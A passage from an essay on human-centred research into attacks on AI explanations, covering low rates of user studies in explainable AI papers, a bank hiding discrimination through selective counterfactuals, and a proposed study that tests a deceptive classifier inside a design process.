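Attack researchers could object that their work is already human-centred because it protects people from trusting false explanations. Concern for people does motivate much of this work, and a defence that exposes discrimination would help applicants even if they had never heard of LIME.

But researchers can protect people without finding out what they need, and most research on explanations has not involved the people who might use them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they probably missed some of these papers, but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7% of the total.

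Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They classified the papers with a language model, which agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked. Their figures don't separate attack papers from the rest of the field. Attack researchers can test their work on people, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with law students and Li and Yin did with online workers.

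Trust is also a poor goal by itself. The woman whom the bank refused because of her sex needs to distrust its explanation, and a defence that made her trust it more would harm her unless it also made the explanation true. She might care less about a reliable explanation than about a reviewer who can reverse the decision, but a researcher would learn this only by asking her.

Design research can also fail the test of whether the people affected can change the aim. Ehsan and colleagues say practitioners and end users could look for seams together, but their own study included no applicants, so by this test it was human-centred for Nadia but not for Ahmed.

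### Can design stop a dishonest bank?

The objection that design methods offer no guarantee against a determined provider is true of a better page or a warning card, because the provider controls both. Martens and colleagues give an example that would pass many design reviews. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had a higher income, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately leaves out another true counterfactual, that it would have approved the loan if she were a man. The explanation is clear and accurate, and it suggests things to change, but it hides the discrimination.

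Technical guarantees also have gaps, because each holds only within its threat model. A determined bank will look for attacks outside it. ExpProof cannot rule out a committed model that deceives LIME, and Wang and Jia's guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes only the explanation.

Design can help applicants by changing who holds the evidence. If the design team's sceptic persuades the bank to let an outside body run matched pairs on the committed model, applicants no longer depend on what the bank says about itself. Their protection then comes from the outside body's access, which a dishonest bank would grant only if the law required it. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals that would make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance. This would relieve applicants of some of the burden of proof, though a company could leave out the risks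 it most wanted to hide.

So the objection shows that design alone cannot secure an explanation. It is a weaker argument against using design to decide which checks applicants need, who should run them and what happens when a check fails.

### Running an attack inside a design process

No published study seems to have run a known explanation attack inside a design process. Ehsan and colleagues came close, since their participants considered the case of a refused loan and tried to think of ways to make the system fail. But they did this on an online whiteboard, and nobody falsified the explanation or had to make a real decision.

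A study could begin by asking applicants, loan officers and debt advisers to design a refusal page and a review procedure. The researchers would then build Slack and colleagues' deceptive classifier and explain its refusals through either an ordinary page with LIME's reasons or the new design. Other people would play the refused applicants and decide whether to appeal, with a cost for appealing and a reward for winning. Some refusals would have to be honest. Otherwise a page that made everybody suspicious would get the best score, even if it led many people to make appeals they were bound to lose.
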